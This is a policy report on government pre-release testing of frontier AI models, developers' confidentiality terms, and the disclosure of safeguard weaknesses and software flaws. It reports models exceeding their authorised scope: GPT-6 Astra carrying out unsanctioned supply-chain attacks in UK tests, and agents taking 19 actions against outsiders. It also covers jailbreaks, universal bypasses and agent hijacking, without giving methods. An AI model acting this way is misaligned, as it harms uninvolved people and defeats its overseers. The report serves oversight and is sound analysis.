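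The same announcement introduced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and related research. NIST said that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* (2026) reports that the three companies had agreed to do this. That goes further than NIST's wording, which describes a practice that a company could presumably stop. The article also says the administration disclosed no details of the agreements.

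The May agreements support testing in classified settings, which complicates what testers and developers owe each other. A developer can waive its own confidentiality but not the government's. If officials classify test results, the developer may be unable to read about its own model unless some of its staff have security clearances.

The clearest public list of terms is in Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on advanced AI. Under the order's voluntary framework, a developer gives officials access to a covered frontier model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. The insider-risk requirements guard against government employees stealing the model, and the use requirements limit what else the government may do with it. CAISI's own agreements may differ, but these terms are a reasonable guide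 to what companies ask for because the agencies had to design the framework with AI developers.

### The British arrangements

British access began at the AI summit in November 2023. According to an independent report on the UK government website, nine leading companies promised there to work with governments to test their next models before and after release. More formal documents followed. In its review of 2025, the AI Security Institute wrote that the government had signed broad memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere that all include commitments to work with the institute. It had also started a research partnership with Google DeepMind that provides for shared data and joint publications. A partnership with Microsoft, announced on the same day as CAISI's, covers tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards.

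The plan for joint publications probably lets Google DeepMind block any paper it helps to write, because scientific collaborations normally require every co-author to approve a paper. Nothing indicates that the company can also block publication of the institute's own evaluations.

In its October 2024 post on early lessons, the AI Security Institute asked developers for a "helpful-only" version of each model, without the usual training to refuse harmful requests. It also wanted to switch off other safeguards, train the model further, and talk to the company's engineers about their own test results. By September 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had given it non-public tools and details of their safeguards, according to the institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*.

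Deeper access improves tests but gives testers more to keep confidential. Testers who attack a public chatbot from the outside learn no company secrets, but those who have read the design of its filters may find it hard to explain a weakness without revealing part of that design.

### Which duties are documented?

An access agreement could impose any of five duties on a government tester. There is much public evidence for only two of them, keeping secrets and returning findings to the developer.

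| Duty to the developer | What the public record supports |
|---|---|
| Keep the model and its details secret | Documented in outline in both countries |
| Give the developer the findings | Documented as a practice, with possible exceptions for national security |
| Let the developer comment before publication | Inferred from ordinary research practice |
| Let the developer strike out trade secrets | Inferred, though the law already requires something similar |
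| Let the developer veto publication | No direct evidence |

#### Secrecy

Testers would owe developers some secrecy even without an agreement. The US Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal a company's trade secrets unless the law authorises it, and English law protects information shared in confidence. UK AISI also follows the government's procedures for commercially sensitive information and has added its own.

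A developer's most important secret is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone who copies them has the model. UK AISI usually accesses closed models through the company's own interface, so it rarely needs to hold the weights. This makes a catastrophic leak much less likely, but testers still learn about unreleased products, launch dates and safeguards.

#### Returning the findings

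Developers want results early enough to act on them. UK AISI wrote in 2024 that it needs enough time to report back before a model's launch. A quick round of automated tests takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and the report, while a thorough expert examination can take several weeks. Companies seem to use what they receive. "They try to fix it, report something back to us," Davies, a computer scientist at the institute, said in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

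But a developer may not receive everything. In 2024 the institute was still working out how to tell a developer about findings that might be relevant to national security. It also wanted to share enough for companies to trust its results without revealing its full methods.

#### Comments and deletions

Public descriptions of the agreements mention no right for developers to comment on a draft. Testers still have a good reason to ask for comments, because it is easy to set up a model wrongly. In September 2026 OpenAI corrected its published scores for GPT-6 Astra on a health test after finding that it had misconfigured the evaluation. If a developer can make that mistake with its own model, so can a government tester with two weeks' access. A company could use its comments to delay a report until after the launch, but a fixed deadline would mostly prevent this.

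The effect of a company's right to strike out trade secrets depends on who decides what counts as one. A company that decides for itself could call an embarrassing score a trade secret, which would make the right close to a veto. If the agency instead decides after hearing from the company, the company loses little that it legitimately needs. The public record doesn't establish which rule CAISI or UK AISI follows.

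#### A veto

No public document gives a developer a veto over either institute's reports, but a veto is possible in principle. NIST's older rules on outside work let a senior manager approve an agreement that limits publication. UK AISI has named companies in unflattering reports, which is some evidence against a veto in Britain.

### The five-year shield in American research agreements

A type of contract in American law, the cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), would let CAISI keep its test results private for years. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory and an outside partner carry out a research project together. Both can contribute staff, equipment, facilities and intellectual property. The partner can also contribute money, but the laboratory can't pay the partner. Congress authorised CRADAs in the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986, largely to help companies turn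 government research into products.

Few companies would take part if a rival could get the results with a freedom-of-information request. The law therefore forbids the agency to disclose trade secrets and confidential business information that it obtains from its partner. It also lets the agency protect information from the joint research, including by refusing freedom-of-information requests, for up to five years after the information is produced. This protection covers only information that would count as a trade secret or confidential business information if it had come from the partner.

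For AI testing, the protection for new results matters most. The ordinary exemption for business secrets may not cover a score that CAISI produced itself, but under a CRADA, CAISI could treat that score as if the developer had supplied it. If CAISI finished a test on 1 September 2026, it could keep the result from requesters until September 2031. Five years is a long time in this field, given that ChatGPT had existed for less than five years as of December 2026.

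But the protection is optional. An agency "may" use it, or publish instead unless it has promised its partner otherwise. The information also has to be something a business could keep secret, which is harder to argue for a score on a model already on sale, since any customer could run a similar test.

#### Are CAISI's agreements of this kind?

The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic probably aren't CRADAs. NIST called them memoranda of understanding in 2024, and the spokesperson used the same term in 2026. When CAISI does sign a CRADA, it uses that name, as in NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026). NIST described the arrangements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI only as "agreements", so it is unclear whether those are CRADAs.

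The label doesn't settle whether any of the five companies has a CRADA. Two parties can state their general aims in a memorandum and then sign a CRADA for a particular project, and NIST doesn't have to announce every one. A freedom-of-information request for the agreements' titles and data clauses would settle this, and it would be hard to argue that the titles are trade secrets. If there is no CRADA, CAISI can't use the five-year protection, so a request for an old score is more likely to succeed.

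The OpenMined agreement could also reduce how much testers have to keep secret. OpenMined is a non-profit that makes software for analysing data without the owner handing it over. It is working with CAISI on ways to run an evaluation when the model, the data or the test questions must stay confidential. If this works well, testers could score a model without learning much else about it, and the developer wouldn't see the questions. The two sides would still have to agree on who may publish the score.

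### Who announces the results?

In September 2025 both institutes left the companies to announce what government testers had found. OpenAI and Anthropic published blog posts about weaknesses that the institutes had helped them find and fix. UK AISI, and later that month NIST, put out short posts that referred readers to the companies' websites for details. This arrangement suits developers well, because a company that announces a weakness together with the repair looks responsible and can decide how much to reveal.

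System cards work in much the same way. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 described tests by both CAISI and UK AISI, but neither institute published its own report devoted to that model, so readers had to rely on OpenAI's account of the findings.

#### The case of GPT-6 Astra

The public could compare a developer's account of GPT-6 Astra with a government's. OpenAI released the model on 3 September 2026. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and better at "staying within its authorized scope". In OpenAI's simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* repeats that Astra is less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions.

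On 28 September the AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than previous OpenAI models had. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through software that the target relies on, so it can harm many people who have nothing to do with the original task.

OpenAI and the institute can both be right, because OpenAI's simulation covered a large range of coding work while the institute looked for one type of serious misconduct. A model can break fewer rules overall and still break one important rule more often. But someone who read only the card would have concluded that Astra had become better at staying within limits in every way, when it seems to have got worse in at least one dangerous way.

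OpenAI had added a caution to the card on 9 September that a lack of observed failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The warning is fair but very general. The card's list of changes runs to 29 September, the day after the institute's post, and includes no response to the post.

The card does more than promote the model. In it, OpenAI disclosed that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its own framework. It also reported worrying results from SecureBio, an outside non-profit that studies biological risks. Astra had earned SecureBio's highest scores so far on two tests, and a version without refusals had produced the first answer to get full marks on a test of evading screening. OpenAI also reported that SecureBio's experts doubted the answer would work reliably in practice.

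The main problem is that the developer controls which findings are published and when. OpenAI chose which outside results to include and how to summarise them, and it published them on the day when most people were paying attention. The institute's post came 25 days later. A government that relies on developers' cards to publish its findings gives up these choices, even if every sentence in the card is true.

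### Does dependence on access make testers soft?

Testers who need a company's permission have a reason not to displease it. The best-known case against voluntary testing is *Safety first?*, published in May 2024 by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society. It reported that three of the four major developers had failed to give UK AISI the access it had requested to their latest models before release. Testers who got access could usually only send prompts to a model, without seeing its training data. They also couldn't be sure that the public would use the same version they had tested.

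The Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation. Many of the evaluators among them thought that current practices suited companies better than regulators or the public. The institute compared AI with medicines, where companies have a say in how to test a drug but the regulator decides whether they may sell it. It proposed legislation that would let UK AISI and other regulators demand models, training data and documents, and block unsafe releases.

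The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument is mainly that voluntary testing is weak. The further charge that it makes testers soft holds only if they hold back criticism to keep their access. UK AISI's behaviour at the time was consistent with that charge. Three days after the Institute published its argument, UK AISI released its first results with the models' names replaced by colours.

#### Would developers leave without confidentiality?

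Defenders of the current arrangements can argue that access depends on confidentiality. If testers published whatever they liked, a developer could stop lending them unreleased models, and nobody in government would get an early warning. This is a real risk because neither country can compel a company to take part. Under the June 2026 executive order, the section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence.

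The reply is right about some kinds of information, such as a model's design, because no sensible company would hand over a model months early if a government report might reveal how it was built. The reply is much weaker for a score published after launch, which exposes no product plans and which outsiders could often check themselves.

It also underestimates how much developers gain from taking part. They get skilled testers at no charge, and these testers can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and hostile states that a company can't get by hiring. They can also tell customers that a government has examined their model. In the United States, refusing to cooperate could hurt a developer. The administration effectively took two Anthropic models off the market with export controls in June 2026, so developers have good reason to stay on friendly terms with officials regardless of what CAISI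 publishes.

#### Cases where the testers weren't soft

The Astra post is good evidence against a strong version of the charge. UK AISI named a company's newest and most important model and reported that it behaved worse than earlier models in a way that matters. The company had advertised the model's good behaviour less than four weeks earlier.

The institute's August 2026 report on its own testing incident is another example. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the institute documented 19 actions against outsiders by agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Star also reported that the institute's staff found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested, including Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

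These findings were unflattering, but that doesn't prove the companies fought them. UK AISI may have shown OpenAI the Astra result well before publication and met no objection. Publishing a finding despite a company's attempt to stop it would be stronger evidence of independence, but such a dispute would probably take place in private.

The access UK AISI received afterwards is more informative. On 1 December it published results from cyber tests of Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra with the models' cyber safeguards disabled, which it could hardly have arranged without OpenAI's help. OpenAI therefore seems to have kept cooperating after an embarrassing report, which defenders of secrecy would not predict.

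A milder version of the charge could still be true. Testers could publish an occasional harsh report and still go easy on companies by leaving other findings unpublished. UK AISI has tested models that it has never named, and outsiders can't tell how many of them did badly.

The American record looks worse. The recent model assessments in NIST's list of CAISI news all cover Chinese models with downloadable weights, which CAISI can test without anyone's permission. One would expect this pattern from a tester that was afraid of losing access.

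However, fear of losing access can't be the whole explanation. In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models called gpt-oss, which CAISI could have tested and reported on without an access agreement, as it did with DeepSeek's models. CAISI used gpt-oss only for comparison in its first DeepSeek report. It may have wanted to protect its wider relationship with OpenAI. It may also have been following its instructions. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* assigns the centre to look for security flaws and "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems and makes it American industry's main contact in government. An office with that mandate would probably publish more about Chinese models than American ones even if it had a legal right to test both.

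## How are weaknesses in AI safeguards disclosed when a government finds them?

Government testers who find a way past a model's safeguards mostly follow coordinated disclosure, the process the software industry developed for security bugs. They warn the developer privately and wait for a fix before publishing. This process works fairly well for ordinary software, but almost every step causes problems when the weakness is in an AI safeguard.

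### The routine for software

Suppose a researcher discovers that a hospital's booking website lets strangers read patients' records. The researcher reports this privately to the company that makes the software, with enough detail for an engineer to reproduce it. The engineer confirms the flaw and writes a patch, and the two sides agree on a publication date, typically within a few months. On that date the company publishes an advisory, the flaw gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), and other hospitals learn they need the patch. The delay keeps the details from attackers while the flaw is unfixed. The deadline matters just as much, because without one the company could do nothing.

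If a flaw affects many companies, a neutral coordinator can tell them all at once. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that AI needs a similar system because no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely under it. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

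In July 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with agencies in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. According to WaterISAC's *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), the guide advises companies to publish a disclosure policy, set up a process for sorting and fixing reports, and consider using an outside coordinator. The *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) starts with a dedicated email address or web form, so that a report reaches someone who can act on it.

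### Where the routine breaks for AI

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, examined 264 vendors and found that 36% offered no channel for reporting vulnerabilities and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks related to AI. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a serious weakness to xAI's safety address and received only an automated reply. A government institute with an access agreement mostly avoids this problem because its testers already talk to the company's engineers.

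Confirming a weakness in an AI safeguard is harder than confirming a software bug, which usually occurs every time or under conditions an engineer can identify. A language model's output is partly random, so the same attack may fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Testers therefore have to report a success rate, and even a low rate is a concern when an attacker can easily try many times. If an attack works 1% of the time and someone tries it 200 times, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

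It is hard to show that a fix has worked, because confirming a low success rate takes many trials. Suppose the developer adjusts a filter and the attack then fails 60 times in a row. If the attempts are independent, the tester can be 95% confident only that the true success rate is below about 5%. To lower that limit to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 consecutive failures, and the result would still cover only that one attack.

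Fixes are also often partial. After a developer retrains a filter, changes a setting or bans accounts, a variant of the attack may still get through. Stricter filters refuse more legitimate questions, so a developer may choose not to fix a weakness completely. Google argues that disclosure programmes are the wrong tool for such problems because solving them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, arguing that defenders can sometimes block a whole class of attacks after seeing a few examples. Both could be right about different weaknesses.

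A partial fix makes it hard to set a publication date. In software, the natural date is the day the patch comes out, but nobody can say when a method of bypassing an AI safeguard will become harmless. Testers therefore tend to disclose that a weakness exists and keep the method private. UK AISI did this in December 2025, when it reported that every system it had tested remained open to some form of bypass (UKTN, *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds*, 2025).

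An attack on one company's model often works on its rivals' models, which also complicates disclosure. In May 2026 *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, covered UK AISI's finding of a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different harmful requests. It advised treating such findings as "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". Telling only one company leaves its rivals exposed, but telling all of them may reveal the first company's weakness to its competitors, which an access agreement could well forbid. The detailed terms of those agreements are secret, so outsiders don't know whether CAISI or UK AISI is allowed to warn other companies.

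Companies can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has brokered an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the public to know how much members use it.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in September 2025

On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a post describing weaknesses that the two government institutes had found in their systems. These posts are probably the best public evidence of how disclosure works when it goes well.

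| Testers and company | Number of reports | Time to fix | Other details made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and OpenAI | Two flaws | One business day | Possible harm to users; success rate of about 50% |
| UK AISI and OpenAI | More than a dozen | Not given | Types of fix; UK AISI's overall verdict |
| Both institutes and Anthropic | Not given | Not given | Five examples; how Anthropic responded |

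According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. A skilled attacker could have taken control of the computers that the agent could reach in that session and impersonated the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections, but then found that attackers could exploit them by combining them with a weakness in the AI itself. CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

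That is very fast, but of all the flaws in the two posts, these were the most like ordinary software bugs, so the engineers had something definite to patch. UK AISI's work on OpenAI's protections against biological misuse took much longer. It began in May and continued through the launches of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI fixed some weaknesses by changing the product, and others by changing how it enforced its rules or by retraining its filters. It didn't disclose how long these fixes took or whether any attacks still worked.

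Readers instead got UK AISI's general verdict that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, finding a universal attack that beat the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would probably have got a real attacker banned. This is useful, but it also implies that such attacks were still possible. OpenAI pointed out that the testers had advantages no criminal would have, including details of the safeguards' design and immunity from bans.

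Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes more kinds of weakness but gives no numbers. Anthropic had patched one group of them. It redesigned the safeguard in response to another finding, because patching that single attack would have left similar ones open. The testers had also recently used an automated system to find a further attack, and Anthropic wrote that it was still using the result to improve its defences. The post therefore disclosed the existence of at least one weakness that Anthropic may not have finished fixing. Software companies usually wait for a fix before disclosing a weakness, but the post doesn't give enough detail about that attack for anyone to copy it.

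CAISI's findings about ChatGPT Agent became public within about two months, which is normal for software, but neither company gave dates or severity ratings for individual reports, so readers can't tell from their posts whether OpenAI's one-day fix was typical. A company would also be unlikely to use a post about a successful partnership to mention a report it had ignored.

### British advice on reports from the public

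Ten days before the companies' posts, the National Cyber Security Centre and UK AISI had published their own thoughts on the subject, the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*. The post is mainly advice for developers who want outsiders to report weak safeguards, through either a bounty programme, which rewards people for finding weaknesses, or a simpler disclosure programme. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* and Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, set out the main recommendations:

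- Developers should first have mature processes for managing security and handling disclosure, because otherwise they might mishandle the reports.
- They should review their safeguards internally and deal with the weaknesses they find before inviting the public to look for more.
- They should define the programme's scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- Reports should be easy to track and reproduce, for example through unique ID numbers and tools for copying and sharing them.

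The last recommendation helps with randomness, because an engineer who can replay an attack many times can measure how often it works. The advice draws on the centre's research and on UK AISI's experience evaluating safeguards and judging a public contest in attacking AI agents.

The post also warns that sorting reports could take a lot of work and that a disclosure programme doesn't automatically make a model safer. It leaves several of the hardest questions for further research, including how to judge severity without knowing where people will use the model, how to handle attacks that work on several companies' models, and how public a programme should be. UK AISI must already have working answers to some of these questions, because it reports weaknesses to more than one company.

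Developers' disclosure programmes still fell well short of this advice when Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed them in August 2026. Only OpenAI and Anthropic offered outsiders any concrete way to report a jailbreak. Anyone reporting a weakness related to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons had to join a bounty programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's agreement barred participants from discussing even repaired weaknesses without the company's consent. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) excluded jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they had. Companies also graded the severity of weaknesses themselves, often by unpublished criteria, and had an obvious incentive to understate it.

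Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed confidentiality agreements that would let researchers warn governments and other affected companies about a weakness, and describe it in general terms after a fix or a set period. In the longer term, they wanted an independent clearinghouse to grade reports, notify every affected developer and publish figures on how long fixes take.

### When the US government gave an order instead

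In June 2026 the US government responded much more abruptly to a reported weakness by putting Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the government gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply on 12 June, and the company suspended access to both models worldwide. The controls lasted until 30 June. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the suspension of Fable 5 to an alleged jailbreak of its cyber safeguards.

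Taking a model offline protects the public immediately, while retraining takes time. But it cuts off every legitimate user, and attackers learn that the model has a weakness worth looking for. Developers who expect this response may be less willing to tell the government about weaknesses they find themselves.

The order probably improved disclosure at Anthropic. The company later opened a channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, which researchers can use without signing a confidentiality agreement. They may tell other affected companies, and may publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to publish a scale for rating the severity of cyber jailbreaks.

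Anthropic kept its stricter rules for weapons-related weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think the difference reflects outside pressure more than the severity of the risk. A less cynical explanation is that organisations can patch their computers after learning of a hacking risk, but the public has no comparable defence against a new pathogen.

### Should CAISI have warned DeepSeek first?

CAISI handled the weaknesses of Chinese models differently. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published their own accounts of the weaknesses in their systems. That same month, CAISI published how often DeepSeek's models complied with malicious requests and hijackers' instructions. There is no public sign that it warned DeepSeek beforehand.

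CAISI's decision to publish its DeepSeek findings without a long delay is defensible. It published success rates but no instructions for reproducing the attacks, and it had used a common jailbreaking technique, so attackers learned very little. A private warning is also most useful when the developer can deliver a fix. DeepSeek could retrain a model and release new weights, but it couldn't update the copies already on other people's computers, and anyone who wanted a more obedient model could retrain the weights to remove the refusals. In May 2026, *Policy Pulse* wrote of DeepSeek V4 Pro that companies handling vulnerability reports now have to allow for modified models that nobody controls. A long delay would mainly have kept businesses from learning about the risk of the models they were using.

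Some of CAISI's findings are also hard to describe as flaws that a developer could patch. For example, GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI had it build attacks as an agent. The safeguard seems to have been missing rather than broken, and Z.ai presumably knew which requests it had trained the model to refuse.

Even so, there is a reasonable case for a warning. Many people use DeepSeek's models through its own app, which the company can change quickly. Other companies run the same weights on their own servers and can add filters. Hijacking mainly harms the person using the agent, who may well be American. If CAISI finds a specific new attack on a Chinese model, it should tell the developer and the largest hosting companies and set a short deadline. Sending DeepSeek the report a few days early, mainly so that it could point out errors, would have been enough for success rates obtained with a known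 technique.

A warning is most valuable just before a developer releases a model's weights. The two institutes published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 at that stage, though it concerned hacking skill. If the testers had found a serious weakness in the model's safeguards, they could have warned the developer, Moonshot AI, a few days before the release, while it could still change the version people would download.

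### GOLD EAGLE and the software flaws that AI finds

AI models also find flaws in other people's software, much faster than human researchers do, so the disclosure problem there is the number of reports. In section 2 of Executive Order 14409, President Trump gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, check that reported flaws are real, decide which to fix first and help distribute the patches.

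The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, GOLD EAGLE, on 14 July and said it was already receiving reports. These arrive through VINCE, CISA's main tool for ordinary coordinated disclosure, which is run by the Carnegie Mellon institute that houses CERT/CC. Software removes duplicates and helps rank the reports, and engineers from industry and government work on fixes (The Record, *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*). According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, GOLD EAGLE adds to existing disclosure programmes without replacing them. It mainly coordinates, so it can't force anyone to fix a flaw (SC Media, *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination*, 2026).

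Experts interviewed for Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) had serious doubts about the clearinghouse. Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, said that CERT/CC didn't have enough analysts for a programme of this size and that, without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. She also warned that a single database of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target" for hackers. Alex Stamos, the security chief at Corridor, thought the private sector was already doing the job well. But several of the experts thought the government could help by telling operators which patches matter most, since it knows more than companies do about what hostile states are trying to attack.

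The problem is real, whether or not GOLD EAGLE is the right answer. In March 2026 the security company Mandiant reported that attackers could exploit a flaw an average of seven days before its patch came out. Attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered flaw into a working attack within minutes. The traditional delay of a few months before disclosure assumes that outsiders are unlikely to find the same flaw in the meantime, and that assumption is becoming much riskier.

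GOLD EAGLE also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from liability when they share certain information about threats. A senior official told reporters at the launch that the effort would be "fundamentally challenged" without the act. According to Protect Democracy, the protections lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025, and Congress has since renewed them for short periods. That makes it hard for a company's lawyers to approve a lasting arrangement. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former security chief at the US immigration service, said little was known about how companies would be protected when they volunteered information.

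The order covers "software vulnerabilities", so a weak refusal in a chatbot may not qualify. Such flaws can still be reported to the same analysts through FLARE-AI, a free tool that researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities released in July 2026. It sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's disclosure process. The tool will work only if developers respond to the reports, and it adds work for a centre that Moussouris already considers understaffed.

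### May the government keep a flaw secret?

The Treasury had to consult several agencies about the clearinghouse, including the NSA, which protects American computer systems and spies on foreign ones. A spy agency sometimes wants a flaw left unfixed so that it can exploit the flaw. The US government decides such cases through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which "equities" means the competing interests of different agencies.

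The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* applies when the government learns of a flaw that is both newly discovered and not publicly known. The White House published these rules in November 2017, after critics accused the government of hoarding flaws. In the best-known case, the NSA told Microsoft about a flaw only after discovering that someone had stolen its own tool for exploiting it.

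The agency that learns of the flaw submits it to the NSA, which serves as the secretariat, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*. A review board then tries to reach a consensus. Its members include agencies whose job is protection, as well as the State and Commerce departments. International Business Times' *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* reports that the review takes up to five days, or less if attackers are already using the flaw. If the board decides to disclose the flaw, the government tells the affected company within seven business days. If the board decides to keep it secret, it must review the case again every year. The policy starts from the assumption that disclosure serves the national interest in "the vast majority of cases".

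AI strengthens the argument for disclosure. A secret flaw is useful to spies only while nobody else knows about it, and GOLD EAGLE needs to remove duplicates because different people keep finding the same flaws. If American companies' models can find a flaw, Chinese companies' models may soon find it too. AI also makes the procedure harder to sustain, because a board that discusses flaws case by case couldn't handle thousands a month.

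Companies that report flaws to GOLD EAGLE will want to know whether the NSA may use them before a patch is ready. The White House's launch announcement doesn't mention the equities process. Companies would probably report more flaws if the government clearly promised to always pass their reports to the people who can fix them.

It is unclear whether the process covers weak AI safeguards. The policy applies to "information systems and technologies", which could include an AI model, but it was written with ordinary software flaws in mind. The government has little reason to hide a weakness in an American chatbot, but it would be much more tempted to keep secret a reliable way to hijack an AI agent used by a foreign ministry. If CAISI found such a weakness in a Chinese model, the NSA, which works with CAISI on the TRAINS taskforce, might well argue against telling the developer.

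## How does classification review apply to AI work at national laboratories?

Before a scientist at a US nuclear-weapons laboratory can post an AI paper online, trained reviewers compare it with written lists of what is secret. The same rules cover what the laboratories contribute to CAISI's TRAINS taskforce. AI work is not exempt, since the Department of Energy states in its policy on generative AI that existing security processes still apply.

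### One AI paper at Los Alamos

Suppose a Los Alamos scientist has trained a language model to write simulation code for metals under extreme pressure. The subject interests nuclear weapons designers as well as planetary scientists, so a paper on this work probably falls in a "classified subject area", which means only that classification guidance exists for the subject. UCOR, a contractor at the Oak Ridge nuclear site, explains in *All materials within a classified subject area must be reviewed* that even unclassified material in such an area needs a review.

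The author starts by uploading the paper to an online system called RASSTI. *National Security Research Center RASSTI for NSRC Articles* (Templeton, 2021) guides staff through the form, which asks for the exact title, the intended use, the sponsor, any cooperative research agreement and whether the work is patentable. Patentability matters because inventors who publish before applying can lose patent rights in many countries. The author also names a derivative classifier and a line manager, who must be different people, and gives them a deadline.

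Papers at Los Alamos don't need to go to its Classification Office if they fall within the lab's list of designated unclassified subject areas, according to *A Handbook for Derivative Classifiers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Sinkula, 2018). A paper on predicting wildfires with AI might qualify, though the one on compressed metals probably wouldn't.

The derivative classifier is usually a senior scientist or engineer with a high-level clearance, who has passed a test and must pass another every two years. Officials have already decided what should be secret and listed the topics and their levels of secrecy in classification guides. The classifier decides only whether the paper reveals anything on those lists, including anything a reader could infer. If the guides don't mention a point, the classifier can't take that as permission and must ask the Classification Office.

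Authors can't easily check their own drafts, because only derivative classifiers may hold the full guides. Other staff can read extracts that give the broad guidance and the reasons for it. The guides are secret because a detailed list of nuclear secrets would help a spy, but an author may learn that a sentence is a problem only after writing it.

*Identifying Classified Information* (2014), a Department of Energy order still in force, requires a paper from a classified subject area to go to the laboratory's classification officer or to a classifier with written authority to clear public releases before publication, even if another classifier has already approved it. At Los Alamos, the Classification Office reviews the paper after the classifier and the manager have finished, then assigns a release number beginning with LA-UR.

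Several other checks happen along the way:

- **Controlled unclassified information.** Some unclassified material still can't go to the public, including certain sensitive details about nuclear facilities. A classifier needs a separate appointment to rule on the nuclear kind.
- **Export control.** A derivative classifier may not do this review, so someone else must.
- **Software.** Los Alamos gives computer code its own number, and the code must meet extra Energy Department requirements before release.
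- **The sponsor.** For some topics, the laboratory must warn the office that paid for the research.

The last requirement comes from the Department of Energy's *Scientific and Technical Information Management*, an order dated 5 August 2026. Before publishing completed research on a "restricted" topic, a laboratory must notify both the sponsoring office and the office that oversees the laboratory. The order does not require their approval, though few laboratories would want to ignore a sponsor's objection.

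The department lists restricted topics in its Science and Technology Risk Matrix, which sorts emerging technologies into categories such as red, yellow and green. The current version took effect in April, after a revision that prioritized AI and machine learning (Department of Energy, 2026). Berkeley Lab's *Research Data Security* tells staff that most of the laboratory's research is unrestricted. But the unmarked version of the matrix omits the restricted topics, so outsiders can't use it to find out which AI research triggers the notice.

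On 5 August, the Department of Energy's *Safeguards and Security Program* (2026) also cancelled separate orders on controlled unclassified and nuclear information and referred laboratories to the federal regulations instead. A cancelled order still binds a contractor until the department changes the contract. Fermilab, a particle-physics laboratory, had its contract updated on 18 August, while UCOR had planned to switch on 1 September to the markings in one of the cancelled orders. Contractors may therefore have followed different rules for the same kind of document for a while.

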